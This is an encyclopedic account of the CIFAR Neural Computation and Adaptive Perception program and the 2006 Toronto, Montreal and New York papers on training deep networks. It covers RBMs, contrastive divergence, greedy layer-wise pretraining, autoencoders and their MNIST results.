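# The CIFAR Neural Computation program and the 2006 deep learning papers

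## Neural networks in the early 2000s and the CIFAR program

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that trains artificial neural networks with several layers of computing units between the input and the output. Most current artificial intelligence uses it. In the early 2000s few researchers worked on such networks, and much of the field considered them outdated. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports networks of researchers from different universities, began a small program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (NCAP). Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, directed it. In 2006 Hinton's group and the groups of two other members, Yoshua Bengio at the Université de Montréal and Yann LeCun at New York University, published four papers on training networks with many layers. This work revived interest in the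 subject, although researchers later dropped most of the papers' methods.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function f to the total. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, the output is y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). In the early 2000s, f was usually S-shaped, such as the logistic function f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. Without f, ten layers could compute nothing that one layer could not, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

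The first layer holds the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the last gives the answer. The layers between them are hidden layers, and a deep network has several. CIFAR's current program page, *Learning in Machines & Brains*, describes each hidden layer as adding a further level of abstraction. In a network that reads handwriting, one layer might respond to short edges, the next to strokes and loops, and a later one to whole digits. Training produces these features by changing the weights, without anyone specifying them by hand.

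A slide deck of Hinton's that the University of Toronto has put online starts with a bad way of doing this. Measure how well the network does on a set of examples, pick one weight, nudge it, measure again, and keep the change if it helped. A network with 784 inputs and 500 units in its first hidden layer has 392,000 weights in that layer alone, so this would take far too long. Backpropagation gets the effect of every weight at once. It compares the output with the correct answer and sends an error signal back down through the layers. If z is the total that enters a unit's curve, the signal δ for unit j is

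δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) × Σₖ wⱼₖ δₖ

where k runs over the units that j feeds into, wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k, and f′ is the slope of the curve. Multiplying δⱼ by the input that arrives along a particular weight gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes with that weight. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the whole cycle repeats, often for many passes through the data.

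This procedure is called supervised learning because it needs a correct answer for each example. LeCun described it to Lee Gomes of *IEEE Spectrum* in *What can a Deep Learning system do that other machine learning systems can't do?* (2015). Someone shows the system a picture of a car, tells it that the picture is a car, lets it adjust its parameters, and then does the same with a chair, a person, and so on for a few million examples. He pointed out that babies learn without such labels that the world has three dimensions and that an object behind another object is still there. Learning from unlabelled data is called unsupervised learning. An unsupervised method looks for regularities in the inputs, such as which pixels tend to be dark together, and one common test of what it has found is whether it can reconstruct an input from a compressed description. In the early 2000s, unsupervised learning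 was attractive partly because unlabelled data was plentiful, while somebody had to pay for labels.

Much of the evidence in the 2006 papers comes from a single set of images, MNIST. LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges assembled it in the 1990s from digits handwritten by American census employees and high-school students. It contains 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grey-scale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Researchers report the percentage of test digits that a method gets wrong, and by the early 2000s the better general-purpose methods had error rates between 1% and 2%. Later improvements therefore look small, since a tenth of a percentage point is ten images. Methods that use the fact that neighbouring pixels belong together, or that train on extra, slightly distorted copies of the digits, also have an advantage over those that receive the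 784 numbers in no particular order.

### Why deep networks looked impractical

Backpropagation was well known by the late 1980s, and its mathematics allows more than one hidden layer. In practice, extra layers often did not improve results or made them worse, and much of the problem came from starting training with random weights.

The formula for δ shows why small starting weights fail. Each layer multiplies the error signal passing down through it by a weight and by the slope of the logistic function, which is never more than ¼. In a chain with one unit per layer and every weight equal to 0.4, each layer passes down at most a tenth of the signal, so at most one part in 100,000 is left after five layers. Real layers have many units whose contributions add up, so the loss is usually less drastic, but the early layers of a deep network did receive tiny gradients and hardly changed from their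 random start. The upper layers then had to learn from the outputs of these nearly random layers.

Large starting weights cause a different problem. They push many of the totals to the flat ends of the S-curve, where the slope is close to zero, and they commit the network from the start to strong, random features. Training then tended to settle on a poor solution, a set of weights that no small adjustment would improve even though far better sets existed. Careful choice of the scale of the starting weights could avoid both problems in a network with one hidden layer, but nobody had a reliable method for networks with five or six layers.

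LeCun's convolutional networks were an important exception to the general view that deep networks could not be trained. In a convolutional network each unit looks at a small patch of the image, and the same weights repeat across all the patches, so a network with several layers has comparatively few weights to learn. LeCun told Tom Mitchell, in the podcast *Machine Learning*, that he arrived at Bell Labs in October 1988 with the code already written, and that within two months it had beaten every earlier result on a collection of some 7,000 zip-code digits. His colleagues turned the method into a commercial product for banks. LeCun told Gregory Piatetsky in *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (2014) that by the end of the 1990s one such system handled between a tenth and a fifth of American checks. But the convolutional design depends on the input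 being an image, or something laid out like one, and it did not solve the problem of training a deep network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

Meanwhile, Vladimir Vapnik and several colleagues in the same department at Bell Labs had developed a rival method, the support vector machine. It classifies a new example by comparing it with certain stored training examples, called support vectors. LeCun described it to Piatetsky as a network with two layers. The first layer has one unit per support vector, and each unit uses a formula called a kernel to measure how similar the input is to its stored example. The second layer takes a weighted sum of the similarities. Finding those weights is a problem with a single best answer, so training on the same data with the same settings gives the same result regardless of the starting point.

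LeCun and Vapnik argued for years about the merits of support vector machines and neural networks. Vapnik argued that a support vector machine gives its user a clear way to control capacity, which is how complicated a pattern the system can fit. A system with too much capacity is more likely to memorise its training data than to learn something general, and Vapnik worried that neural networks had no equally good way to control it. LeCun thought capacity was secondary. Recognising an object whatever its position, size or lighting requires computing a very complicated function with a limited amount of calculation. He held that a kernel machine, such as a support vector machine, could not do this efficiently when working directly on pixels, because it compared inputs with templates and learned no features of its own. LeCun recalled getting into trouble for calling kernel methods glorified template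 matching.

LeCun and Hinton give different reasons for the field's move to Vapnik's approach. LeCun complained to Mitchell that people left neural networks, which worked very well, for methods with easier theory. He considers this bad methodology. In a joint interview with Bengio and LeCun, quoted in Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, Hinton said that the other methods of the 1990s were easier for a novice to apply and "did as well or better than neural nets on many problems". Hinton had every reason to defend neural networks, which makes his concession somewhat more credible. A researcher choosing a method in 2002 for a few thousand labelled examples would have had good grounds to pick a support vector machine.

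### The program

Hinton's connection with CIFAR dates from 1987. The institute had opened in 1982 and launched its first program, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, the following year, according to CIFAR's timeline, *It's only impossible until it's not*. Toronto Life reports that Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh because he objected to the Reagan government's interference in Central America and disliked the Department of Defense paying for most American research on AI. He told Liz Do in *Reach 2025* (2025), a CIFAR publication, that he came to Canada "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship". His curriculum vitae at the University of Toronto dates that fellowship from 1987 to 1998 and again from 2004 to 2014. He left Toronto in 1998 to set up the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London and returned in 2001.

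Back in Canada, Hinton took his idea for a new program to CIFAR. He, Bengio, the computer vision researcher David Fleet and others submitted a proposal, which the institute accepted in 2004. Kathleen Sandusky quotes its aim in CIFAR's *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024). The members would draw on many disciplines to find out how the brain learns and interprets visual information, and would use their findings to build machines "capable of learning in ways similar to humans". This aim concerned vision and the brain as much as computing, and the quoted passage does not mention training many-layered networks. The program's members were similarly varied, and included neuroscientists, biologists, physicists, psychologists and electrical engineers as well as computer scientists, according to CIFAR's *Our Story*.

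Elissa Strome, who runs CIFAR's national AI strategy, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the concept was unpopular in 2004 and that funding for it was hard to find, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. CIFAR has an interest in presenting itself as an early backer of an unpopular idea, but the researchers' own recollections agree with her account. The program was also a modest part of CIFAR's work. An Industry Canada planning document for 2006–07 lists it as one of twelve programs, alongside others on institutions and growth and on quantum materials.

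Sandusky names Bengio, LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov as early members, and within Canada also Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey, Nando de Freitas and Fleet. The list mixes people who joined at different stages. Salakhutdinov, for example, was working at a Toronto bank in 2005 when he ran into Hinton, his former professor, on the street. Hinton took him to his office to see "something really cool", a way of training a network one layer at a time, and Salakhutdinov left banking to do a doctorate. He told the story to Murad Hemmadi for *Rogue to vogue* (2023), an article in the Canadian business publication The Logic.

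Several of the senior members had known each other for years before the program began. LeCun met Hinton in France in 1985 and spent a postdoctoral year with him in Toronto from 1987. Bengio and LeCun worked together at Bell Labs in the early 1990s, as Communications of the ACM notes. The program gave them a regular occasion to meet and a way for their students to get to know each other too.

The summer school was the part of the program that helped students most. It was modeled on the Connectionist Models Summer School, which Hinton had led in the United States in the 1980s and where LeCun, then a student, had presented his own early version of backpropagation. The first CIFAR school took place in July 2005 with 28 participants. Hemmadi (2024), in *'Future leaders'*, describes a windowless room in a 1960s building at the University of Toronto, with furniture from the 1990s. (His earlier article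 put the early classes at about 15 people, but CIFAR also gives 28 for the first.) Salakhutdinov described the gathering as "Geoff Hinton's buddies coming together". Hinton lectured on neural networks. In the mornings professors gave tutorials and students presented their research, and on some afternoons everyone wrote code to see what the new models could do.

Ideas spread quickly in such a small group. Graham Taylor, then a doctoral student in Toronto, once watched one of Bengio's students demonstrate a working solution to a problem Taylor had already spent months on. He told Hemmadi that the two universities had a friendly rivalry. This contact helps explain why groups in three cities published closely related methods within a few months of one another.

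Journalists give widely differing figures for the program's budget, and CIFAR's own histories give none. The acknowledgements in the papers are a better guide to who paid for what. In the paper on deep belief nets, the first of the four, Hinton and his co-authors thank Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation, the Canada Foundation for Innovation and the Ontario Innovation Trust for funding. They mention CIFAR only because Hinton held one of its fellowships. The acknowledgements therefore don't establish that CIFAR funded the research behind the papers. A 2006 paper is "program-linked" in the sense that its senior author belonged to NCAP and the work circulated among people in the program's network. LeCun, as an editor of the journal Neural Computation, communicated the deep belief nets paper, and his student Marc'Aurelio Ranzato presented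 the New York group's work on sparse features at the 2006 summer school.

### The "deep learning conspiracy" and the name

The members liked to joke about their position. In the *Spectrum* interview LeCun called Hinton, Bengio and himself "the so-called 'Deep Learning conspiracy'". A year earlier he had told Piatetsky that around 2003 the three had begun "a kind of 'conspiracy'" to make the machine learning community care again about learning representations, rather than training simple classifiers on hand-designed features. He said they gained some traction only in 2006 or 2007. *The Oral History of AI*, Edge AI and Vision Alliance's account of another interview with LeCun, dates the joke to between 1996 and 2002. The 2003 date is more plausible, since LeCun spent most of that earlier period working on compressing scanned documents and returned to neural networks only in 2002, but both accounts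 rely on memories from at least a decade later. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who disputes the credit the three have received, wrote in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that they "call themselves" by the name.

Neural network researchers had difficulty getting published. Hugo Larochelle, a doctoral student of Bengio's, gave Hemmadi the gist of a review of his first paper on deep learning: "The ideas are interesting. But it's using neural networks, so no thank you." LeCun told Mitchell that the group's papers were mostly rejected until about 2007 or 2008, when enough people had entered the subject to provide knowledgeable reviewers. Acceptance took longer in computer vision. A paper LeCun's group submitted to the field's main conference in 2011 got three very negative reviews, although by his account its network labelled images as accurately as the best existing system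 and ran fifty times faster than the runner-up. One reviewer asked why anyone would learn features that could be wired in by hand.

These accounts come from the researchers whose ideas won out, so they should probably be discounted somewhat. Good papers get bad reviews in every field. The leading machine learning conference, Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS, now NeurIPS), accepted both the Montreal and the New York papers in 2006, and one of Hinton's two appeared in Science. Reviewers were evidently willing to accept a neural network paper that had a new idea and good results. But LeCun told Mitchell that in 2007 the NIPS organisers rejected a proposal for an official workshop on deep learning, so the group used CIFAR's money to hold what he calls a pirate workshop. Hundreds of people came. This may have been the program's most effective spending of those years, since its main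 purpose was to bring people together.

In the same conversation LeCun said that the group had "rebranded" neural networks as deep learning because the old name invited mockery and a new one could cover a somewhat wider range of methods. He knew the tactic had worked before. When research on the perceptron, the learning machine of the 1950s, fell out of favour in the late 1960s, some of its researchers continued much the same work under the names adaptive filters and statistical pattern recognition.

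Rina Dechter had already used the phrase "deep learning" in a 1986 paper on constraint satisfaction, where it meant that a search program, on reaching a dead end, works out and records the smallest set of choices responsible. Igor Aizenberg and colleagues applied the phrase to neural networks in a 2000 book. Neither use became the name of a field. LeCun does not claim that his group invented the term, and he told Mitchell that they cannot remember who suggested it. "Rebranded" fairly describes how a community came to present itself, and the change was under way before the pirate workshop, since the word "deep" was already in the titles of two of the 2006 papers, one from Toronto and one from Montreal.

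## Training deep networks by stacking restricted Boltzmann machines

*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, a Toronto paper by Hinton, Osindero and Teh, is about generative models, which learn to produce new data resembling the training examples. *Neural Computation* received it in June 2005, a month before the first summer school, and published it in 2006. The layer-by-layer method arose from an old difficulty with generative models, which is working out the hidden causes behind an image.

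### Explaining away

A belief net is a network whose connections run in one direction, from causes to effects. In the kind that Hinton and colleagues used, each unit is either on (1) or off (0), and the probability that it turns on is the logistic function of its total input. To generate an image, a program picks states for the top layer, uses them to compute the probabilities for the layer below, picks states there, and continues down to the pixels. Learning also requires inference, which runs from the pixels up to the causes. Before the program can adjust the connection weights, it has to estimate which causes were active for each training image.

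The paper's example of the problem is a house that jumps when an earthquake strikes or a truck hits it. The unit for each cause has a bias of −10, so it is on in about one case in 22,000. The "house jumps" unit has a bias of −20 and receives +20 from each active cause. With neither cause, its total is −20 and the chance of a jump is about two in a billion. With one cause, the total is 0 and the chance is one half. With both, a jump is almost certain.

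Suppose the house has jumped. Multiplying the probability of each combination of causes by the chance that it makes the house jump gives almost exactly 50% for the earthquake alone and 50% for the truck alone. The chance that both happened is about 1 in 22,000, because that would require two rare events. Although the causes were independent before the house jumped, evidence for one is now evidence against the other. This effect is called explaining away. A program that ignored it and gave each cause an independent 50% chance would assign a probability of 25% to both causes and 25% to neither, so half of the total probability would go to explanations that almost never hold.

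A program can list the four combinations of two causes, but 500 hidden units have 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations, which is far too many to list. In a 2007 talk, *An efficient way to learn deep generative models*, Hinton pointed out a further difficulty in nets with several layers. The probability of a cause before the image is seen depends on all the layers above it, so learning the bottom weights requires knowing the top ones. Earlier methods either sampled possible explanations, which was very slow, or treated the causes as independent and accepted the resulting errors.

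### Restricted Boltzmann machines and contrastive divergence

Paul Smolensky had introduced a network without this problem in 1986. A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has one layer of visible units, which hold the data, and one layer of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, the connections work equally in both directions, and there are none within a layer. Each joint state of the visible units v and hidden units h has an energy:

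E(v, h) = −Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ − Σᵢⱼ vᵢhⱼwᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are biases and wᵢⱼ is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j. The probability of the joint state is e^(−E(v, h)) / Z, where Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible states, so lower energy means higher probability. A positive weight makes its two units more likely to be on together. Because the formula has no term linking one hidden unit to another, each hidden unit turns on independently of the others once the pixels are fixed, with probability f(bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ), and inference takes a single step.

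The difficulty is in the learning. The aim is to raise the probability of the training images, and Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, gives the gradient for one weight as

∂ log p(v) / ∂wᵢⱼ = ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩model

The angle brackets stand for averages, in this case how often the two units are on together. The data term is easy to measure by setting the visible units to training images. The model term is the same average when the RBM runs freely. Estimating it requires Gibbs sampling, which alternates between updating the hidden units from the visible ones and the visible units from the hidden ones. The updates must continue until the starting point no longer matters, which can take a very long time.

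Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed going back and forth only once, starting from a training image. The program sets the visible units to the image and picks states for the hidden units. It uses these to produce a reconstruction of the image, and then computes the hidden units again from the reconstruction. The change in each weight is

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction)

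where ε is a small learning rate. Take one pixel and one hidden unit, and suppose that they are on together for 40 of 100 training images but for only 25 of the reconstructions. With ε = 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.015. The next time this hidden unit is on, the pixel is slightly more likely to be on in the reconstruction. If the pair were on together more often in the reconstructions than in the data, the weight would fall, and when the two frequencies match it stays where it is.

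One-step contrastive divergence is not a close approximation to the exact learning rule. In tests on 1,000 networks small enough for exact calculation, Hinton found that a single update lowered the probability of the training data in only two. But the rule does not follow the gradient of the log probability, and Ilya Sutskever and Tijmen Tieleman later showed that it does not follow the gradient of any function. In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks*, Salakhutdinov and Murray (2008) measured the effect of the approximation on MNIST digits, using RBMs with 500 hidden units. One-step training gave test images an average log probability of about −125.5. Gradually increasing the number of steps to 25 raised this to −86.3, which makes a typical test digit about 10¹⁷ times more probable. One-step contrastive divergence is therefore a poor way to fit a generative model. Hinton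 later took the view, in the lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, that a method for learning layers of features doesn't need to approximate the exact rule well.

### An RBM as an infinitely deep network

The 2006 paper added a connection between RBMs and belief nets. In a belief net with one hidden layer, the causes are independent until the data make them dependent. If the causes started out with exactly the opposite dependence, the two dependences would cancel. In the house example, earthquakes and truck accidents would have to tend to happen together. Hinton and colleagues call this starting distribution a complementary prior. In a conference version of the work, *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* (2005), Hinton remarked that complementary priors "seem about as probable as father Christmas".

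An RBM provides a complementary prior. Gibbs sampling in an RBM alternates between updating the hidden and visible units, using the same weights each time. Treating each update as a separate layer gives a belief net with infinitely many layers that all share one set of weights, called tied weights. A pass from the top of this net to the bottom makes the same random choices as an RBM running until it settles, so the two define the same distribution over images. Because the hidden units of an RBM are independent given the pixels, the units in the first hidden layer of the infinite net are too, with the layers above them acting as the complementary prior.

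The equivalence also accounts for the learning rules. Because the layers share their weights, the gradient for a weight is a sum of contributions from every pair of neighbouring layers. Write v⁰ and h⁰ for the states of the two units in the image and the first hidden layer, v¹ and h¹ for those in the next two layers, and so on. The sum is

⟨h⁰(v⁰ − v¹)⟩ + ⟨v¹(h⁰ − h¹)⟩ + ⟨h¹(v¹ − v²)⟩ + …

Multiplying out the brackets gives −v¹h⁰ and then +v¹h⁰, −v¹h¹ and then +v¹h¹, and so on up the stack. Everything cancels except the first and last products, leaving ⟨v⁰h⁰⟩ − ⟨v^∞h^∞⟩, which is the exact gradient for an RBM. Keeping only the first two brackets leaves ⟨v⁰h⁰⟩ − ⟨v¹h¹⟩, which is contrastive divergence. Contrastive divergence therefore ignores the higher layers' contributions. This does little harm when the weights are small, because the states of the higher layers hardly depend on the image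 and their contributions average nearly zero.

### The greedy algorithm

Training a deep network then takes the following steps:

1. Train an RBM on the images. This is equivalent to training the infinite net with all its weights tied.
2. Freeze the weights of this RBM, and pass every training image up through them to get states for the first hidden layer.
3. Treat these states as a new set of data and train a second RBM on them. In the infinite net, this unties the higher weights from the frozen ones but keeps them tied to one another.
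4. Freeze the second RBM and repeat for as many layers as desired.

The algorithm is "greedy" because it trains each layer as well as it can without regard to later layers. The result is a deep belief net, in which the top two layers form an RBM and all the connections below them point down towards the data. In the 2002 paper Hinton had already trained a second hidden layer on the outputs of the first, but he only added the scores from the two layers to classify digits. He credits Teh with first proposing to join the layers into a single hybrid model.

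The paper gives a proof that extra layers help. Let Q(h|v) be the probability that the frozen weights give to hidden state h for image v. For any choice of Q,

log p(v) ≥ Σₕ Q(h|v)[log p(h) + log p(v|h)] − Σₕ Q(h|v) log Q(h|v)

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound on the log probability of the image, log p(v). The closer Q is to the true distribution of causes, the smaller the gap between the two sides. At the moment of freezing, all the weights are still tied, so Q is exact and the two sides are equal. Freezing fixes Q and p(v|h), so only p(h), the model of the hidden states, can still change. Training the second RBM on the hidden states raises the average of log p(h), which raises the bound. Inference through the frozen weights is then no longer exact, but log p(v) still rises, because it is at least as high as the new bound, which is higher than the old log p(v).

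The guarantee is weaker from the third RBM onwards because the bound no longer starts out equal to log p(v). The bound still rises, but log p(v) itself can fall. The 2005 version of the paper stated that adding layers would never lower the log probability of the data, while the journal version states only that it will never lower the bound.

The proof also assumes that each new RBM raises the average of log p(h). This is guaranteed only if the RBM starts from the weights of the one below, which is simplest when all the layers are the same size, and learns by following the exact gradient. Contrastive divergence does not follow that gradient and can lower the average, so the guarantee no longer holds when it is used, as Hinton and colleagues acknowledge. According to Salakhutdinov and Murray, researchers did not usually start new layers from the old weights either. Hinton concedes in his lecture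 slides that the proof "only applies to unreal cases". The proof gives a good reason to expect stacking to work, but experiments have to show whether it worked for a particular network.

### Results on handwritten digits

The network for MNIST had 784 pixel inputs, two hidden layers of 500 units each and a top layer of 2,000, with about 1.7 million weights. Ten label units, one for each digit, joined the second hidden layer as input to the top RBM, so the lower layers learned without labels and the top RBM learned which labels go with which features. To classify an image, the program passed it up to the second hidden layer, turned on each label unit in turn, and picked the label with the highest probability under the top RBM.

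Greedy training on 44,000 images took a few hours per layer and gave a test error of 2.49%. Hinton and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights together with the up-down algorithm, which gives each pair of lower layers separate weights for going up (inference) and going down (generation). After an upward pass from a training image, the program adjusts the downward weights so that each layer better reconstructs the one below. It then runs the top RBM for a few steps, updates it by contrastive divergence, and makes a downward pass. Finally, it adjusts the upward weights to better recover the states that produced each layer. After 300 passes through the data, the error was 1.39%. Further training on all 60,000 images reduced it to 1.25%, and the whole process took about a week.

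| Method | Uses image geometry | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief net, greedy training only | No | 2.49% |
| Deep belief net, after fine-tuning | No | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | No | 1.4% |
| Backpropagation, hidden layers of 500 and 300 | No | 1.51% |
| Backpropagation, one hidden layer of 800 | No | 1.53% |
| Nearest neighbour, best version | No | 2.8% |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 0.95% |
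| Convolutional network, with extra distorted images | Yes | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract describes the result as better than "the best discriminative learning algorithms", meaning methods that train only to tell classes apart. This holds only for methods that receive the pixels in no particular order, since convolutional networks trained by ordinary backpropagation already did much better. Even among the general-purpose methods, the gap between 1.25% and 1.4% is only 15 images. When the researchers trained the finished network for another six weeks, its test error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%, a range of 19 images. The conference version had also reported error rates of 1.1% or 1.0% for the best support vector machines, lower than the new model's. Without the slow fine-tuning, the deep belief net did worse than plain backpropagation.

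The result was still impressive for a model that could also generate new images of a digit when that digit's label was switched on and the top RBM was left to run. The network also had three hidden layers, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, and researchers had found such networks very hard to train from random weights.

### The autoencoder paper in Science

The second Toronto paper, *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (Hinton and Salakhutdinov, July 2006), used the same stack of RBMs, but to train deep autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the input into a short code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into a copy of the input. The standard way to produce such codes was principal components analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the data vary most and describes each example by its position along them. Unlike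 PCA, a deep autoencoder can combine its inputs nonlinearly.

The method first trains a stack of RBMs, each on the outputs of the one below, down to a small code layer. It then "unrolls" the stack, using the weights as the encoder and a copy in reverse order as the decoder, so four RBMs give a network with eight layers of weights. Finally, it replaces the random on-off states with ordinary numerical outputs and fine-tunes the whole network by backpropagation to reduce the reconstruction error. Changing the pretraining settings did not significantly affect the final results. Hinton and Salakhutdinov concluded that the exact weights from pretraining do not matter as long as they lie in a good region to start fine-tuning from.

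Hinton and Salakhutdinov tested pretraining on artificial images of curves, each of which a program had drawn from three random points. The six coordinates of these points describe an image completely, although their relation to its 784 pixels is highly nonlinear. An autoencoder with five hidden layers between the image and a six-number code reconstructed the curves almost perfectly. Its average squared error was 1.44, against 5.90 for PCA with 18 numbers. Without pretraining, the same network produced the average of the training images for every input, even after prolonged fine-tuning. This is the most direct evidence in either Toronto paper that pretraining made a deep network trainable, although researchers later managed to train deep autoencoders without it.

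The paper's supplement reports that a shallow autoencoder, with one hidden layer between the image and the code, learned the curves without pretraining, though more slowly than with it. With about the same number of weights, a deep autoencoder did slightly better than a shallow one, but this advantage disappeared as the number of weights increased. The curves experiment is thus good evidence that pretraining works for training deep networks, but fairly weak evidence that the task needed a deep network.

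On MNIST, the autoencoder's 30-number codes gave an average squared error of 3.00, against 13.87 for PCA with the same number of components. Part of that gap comes from the output units, since a version of PCA with logistic outputs scored 8.01. On small patches of face photographs, the relative difference was much smaller, 126 against 135. The test patches came from ten people who were not in the training set. The researchers argued that squared error understates the improvement, because the autoencoder kept more of the fine detail that people notice.

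Hinton and Salakhutdinov also applied the method to text, using 804,414 newswire stories. They represented each story by the relative frequencies of the 2,000 most common word stems and trained an autoencoder on half of the stories to compress these 2,000 numbers to ten. They then used each of the remaining 402,207 stories as a query, retrieved the stories with the most similar codes, and counted how many had the same topic as the query. Human editors had assigned the topics, which the autoencoder did not use in training. The autoencoder clearly outperformed latent semantic analysis, a standard retrieval method based on PCA.

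Finally, Hinton and Salakhutdinov returned to digit classification with a simpler method than the up-down algorithm. They pretrained a network with hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units without labels, added ten output units, and trained the whole network by backpropagation with a small learning rate. The error was 1.2%. They attributed the improvement to images containing far more information than labels. A label that picks one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits, so a network that learns mostly from the images can have many more weights without memorising the training set. Training on the labels then only has to adjust features the network has already learned.

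This recipe was easier to copy than the deep belief net, and after pretraining it needed only a standard algorithm. But the paper compares its 1.2% with a published 1.6% for backpropagation from random weights, though the deep belief nets paper had listed 1.51%. The 1.6% also came from a smaller network with a single hidden layer, so the comparison does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of size and depth. Isolating the effect of pretraining requires training the same deep network with and without it, which Bengio's group in Montreal did.

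## Autoencoder and sparse-code layers, and tests of why pretraining helped

In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, presented at NIPS in December 2006, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues tried to find out which parts of Hinton's method mattered. They suspected that it worked because it trained the layers one at a time, trained them without labels and so kept information about the input, and then fine-tuned the whole network for the actual task. In their experiments, they removed or replaced these parts.

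### The case for depth

The Montreal group also had a theoretical reason to want deep networks, which they illustrated with the parity function, which returns 1 if an odd number of its d input bits are on. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so the inputs most similar to a given input all have the opposite answer. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples, so the number of examples and parameters it needs for parity grows as 2ᵈ. A neural network with one hidden layer needs on the order of d² parameters. A network with about log₂ d layers needs only on the order of d, because it can compute the parity of each pair of bits, then of each pair of results, and so on. For 32 bits, ignoring constant factors, the three figures are about 4 billion, 1,024 and 32.

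Parity is therefore a strong argument against kernel machines but a fairly weak one against shallow neural networks, since 1,024 parameters is easily manageable. Bengio and colleagues drew a stronger contrast from the theory of logic circuits. Some functions that a circuit can compute with log d layers of about d elements each may need about 2ᵈ elements in a circuit with only two layers. Multiplying two d-bit numbers is one of their examples.

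These results are about what a network can represent with a given number of units. They don't show that training will find the compact solution, or that recognising a digit is much like computing parity. Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had published little about the poor results of deep networks in practice, because they were negative.

### Autoencoders in place of RBMs

The group's main change to Hinton's method was to replace the RBM at each layer with a small autoencoder. For an input x with values between 0 and 1, the hidden layer h and the reconstruction p are

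h = f(b + Wx)  and  p = f(c + Wᵀh)

where f is the logistic function, b and c are biases, and Wᵀ is the same weight matrix W used in the opposite direction. Training minimises the cross-entropy

R = −Σᵢ [xᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

If a pixel is fully on, a reconstruction of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1, and one of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3. After training, the program keeps W and b, discards c, and uses h as the input to the next autoencoder. Unlike the deep autoencoder in *Science*, each autoencoder here has a single hidden layer and serves only to set that layer's starting weights. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient of R, so the method doesn't need random sampling or contrastive divergence.

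An autoencoder with at least as many hidden units as inputs could copy its input and learn nothing useful. In an August 2006 technical report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that hidden layers that did not shrink from one level to the next worked well anyway. They thought that weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the small steps of gradient descent probably kept the network from learning to copy.

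Another variant uses labels in pretraining. It trains a network with one hidden layer to classify the digits, discards the output layer, and keeps the hidden layer. It then trains a second hidden layer in the same way on the outputs of the first. This procedure is also greedy and layer-wise, so comparing it with the autoencoder version tests whether unsupervised learning matters.

All the networks finished with ordinary supervised training of every layer. The deep networks had three to five hidden layers, usually with around 500 units each. The table gives their error rates on MNIST and the results of a second experiment that limited the top hidden layer to 20 units.

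| Network | Test error | Training error, 20 top units | Test error, 20 top units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep belief net pretraining | 1.2% | 0.008% | 1.5% |
| Deep, autoencoder pretraining | 1.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Deep, supervised pretraining | 2.0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Deep, no pretraining | 2.4% | 0.59% | 2.2% |
| Shallow, no pretraining | 1.9% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

In the first experiment, the deep network without pretraining did worse than the shallow one, but with unsupervised pretraining it did better. Supervised pretraining helped much less. Bengio and colleagues suggested that this method was too greedy. A layer trained only to help a one-hidden-layer network classify digits may discard information that such a network cannot use but later layers could.

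The RBM's advantage over the autoencoder was only 20 test images. In the August report both methods had an error of 1.4%, and the group had run fewer experiments with the deep belief net because it was slower to train. The difference may therefore come largely from tuning. The report also describes a version that trained all the RBMs at once, with each still modelling only its own input, and this worked at least as well as adding them one by one. Giving every layer its own unsupervised task seems to have mattered, but neither the RBM nor the strict order of training was essential.

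### The 20-unit test

In the first experiment, every network fitted the training set almost perfectly. Even those without pretraining got only 0.004% of the training images wrong. This is hard to reconcile with Bengio and colleagues' belief that pretraining helped optimization, meaning that it let gradient descent reach a better fit to the training data instead of getting stuck in a poor solution.

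They argued that the top hidden layer and the output layer form a shallow network. With hundreds of hidden units, this network could learn the training digits even if the layers below had barely improved on their random start. They limited the top hidden layer to 20 units to prevent this, because a layer that small would need good features from below.

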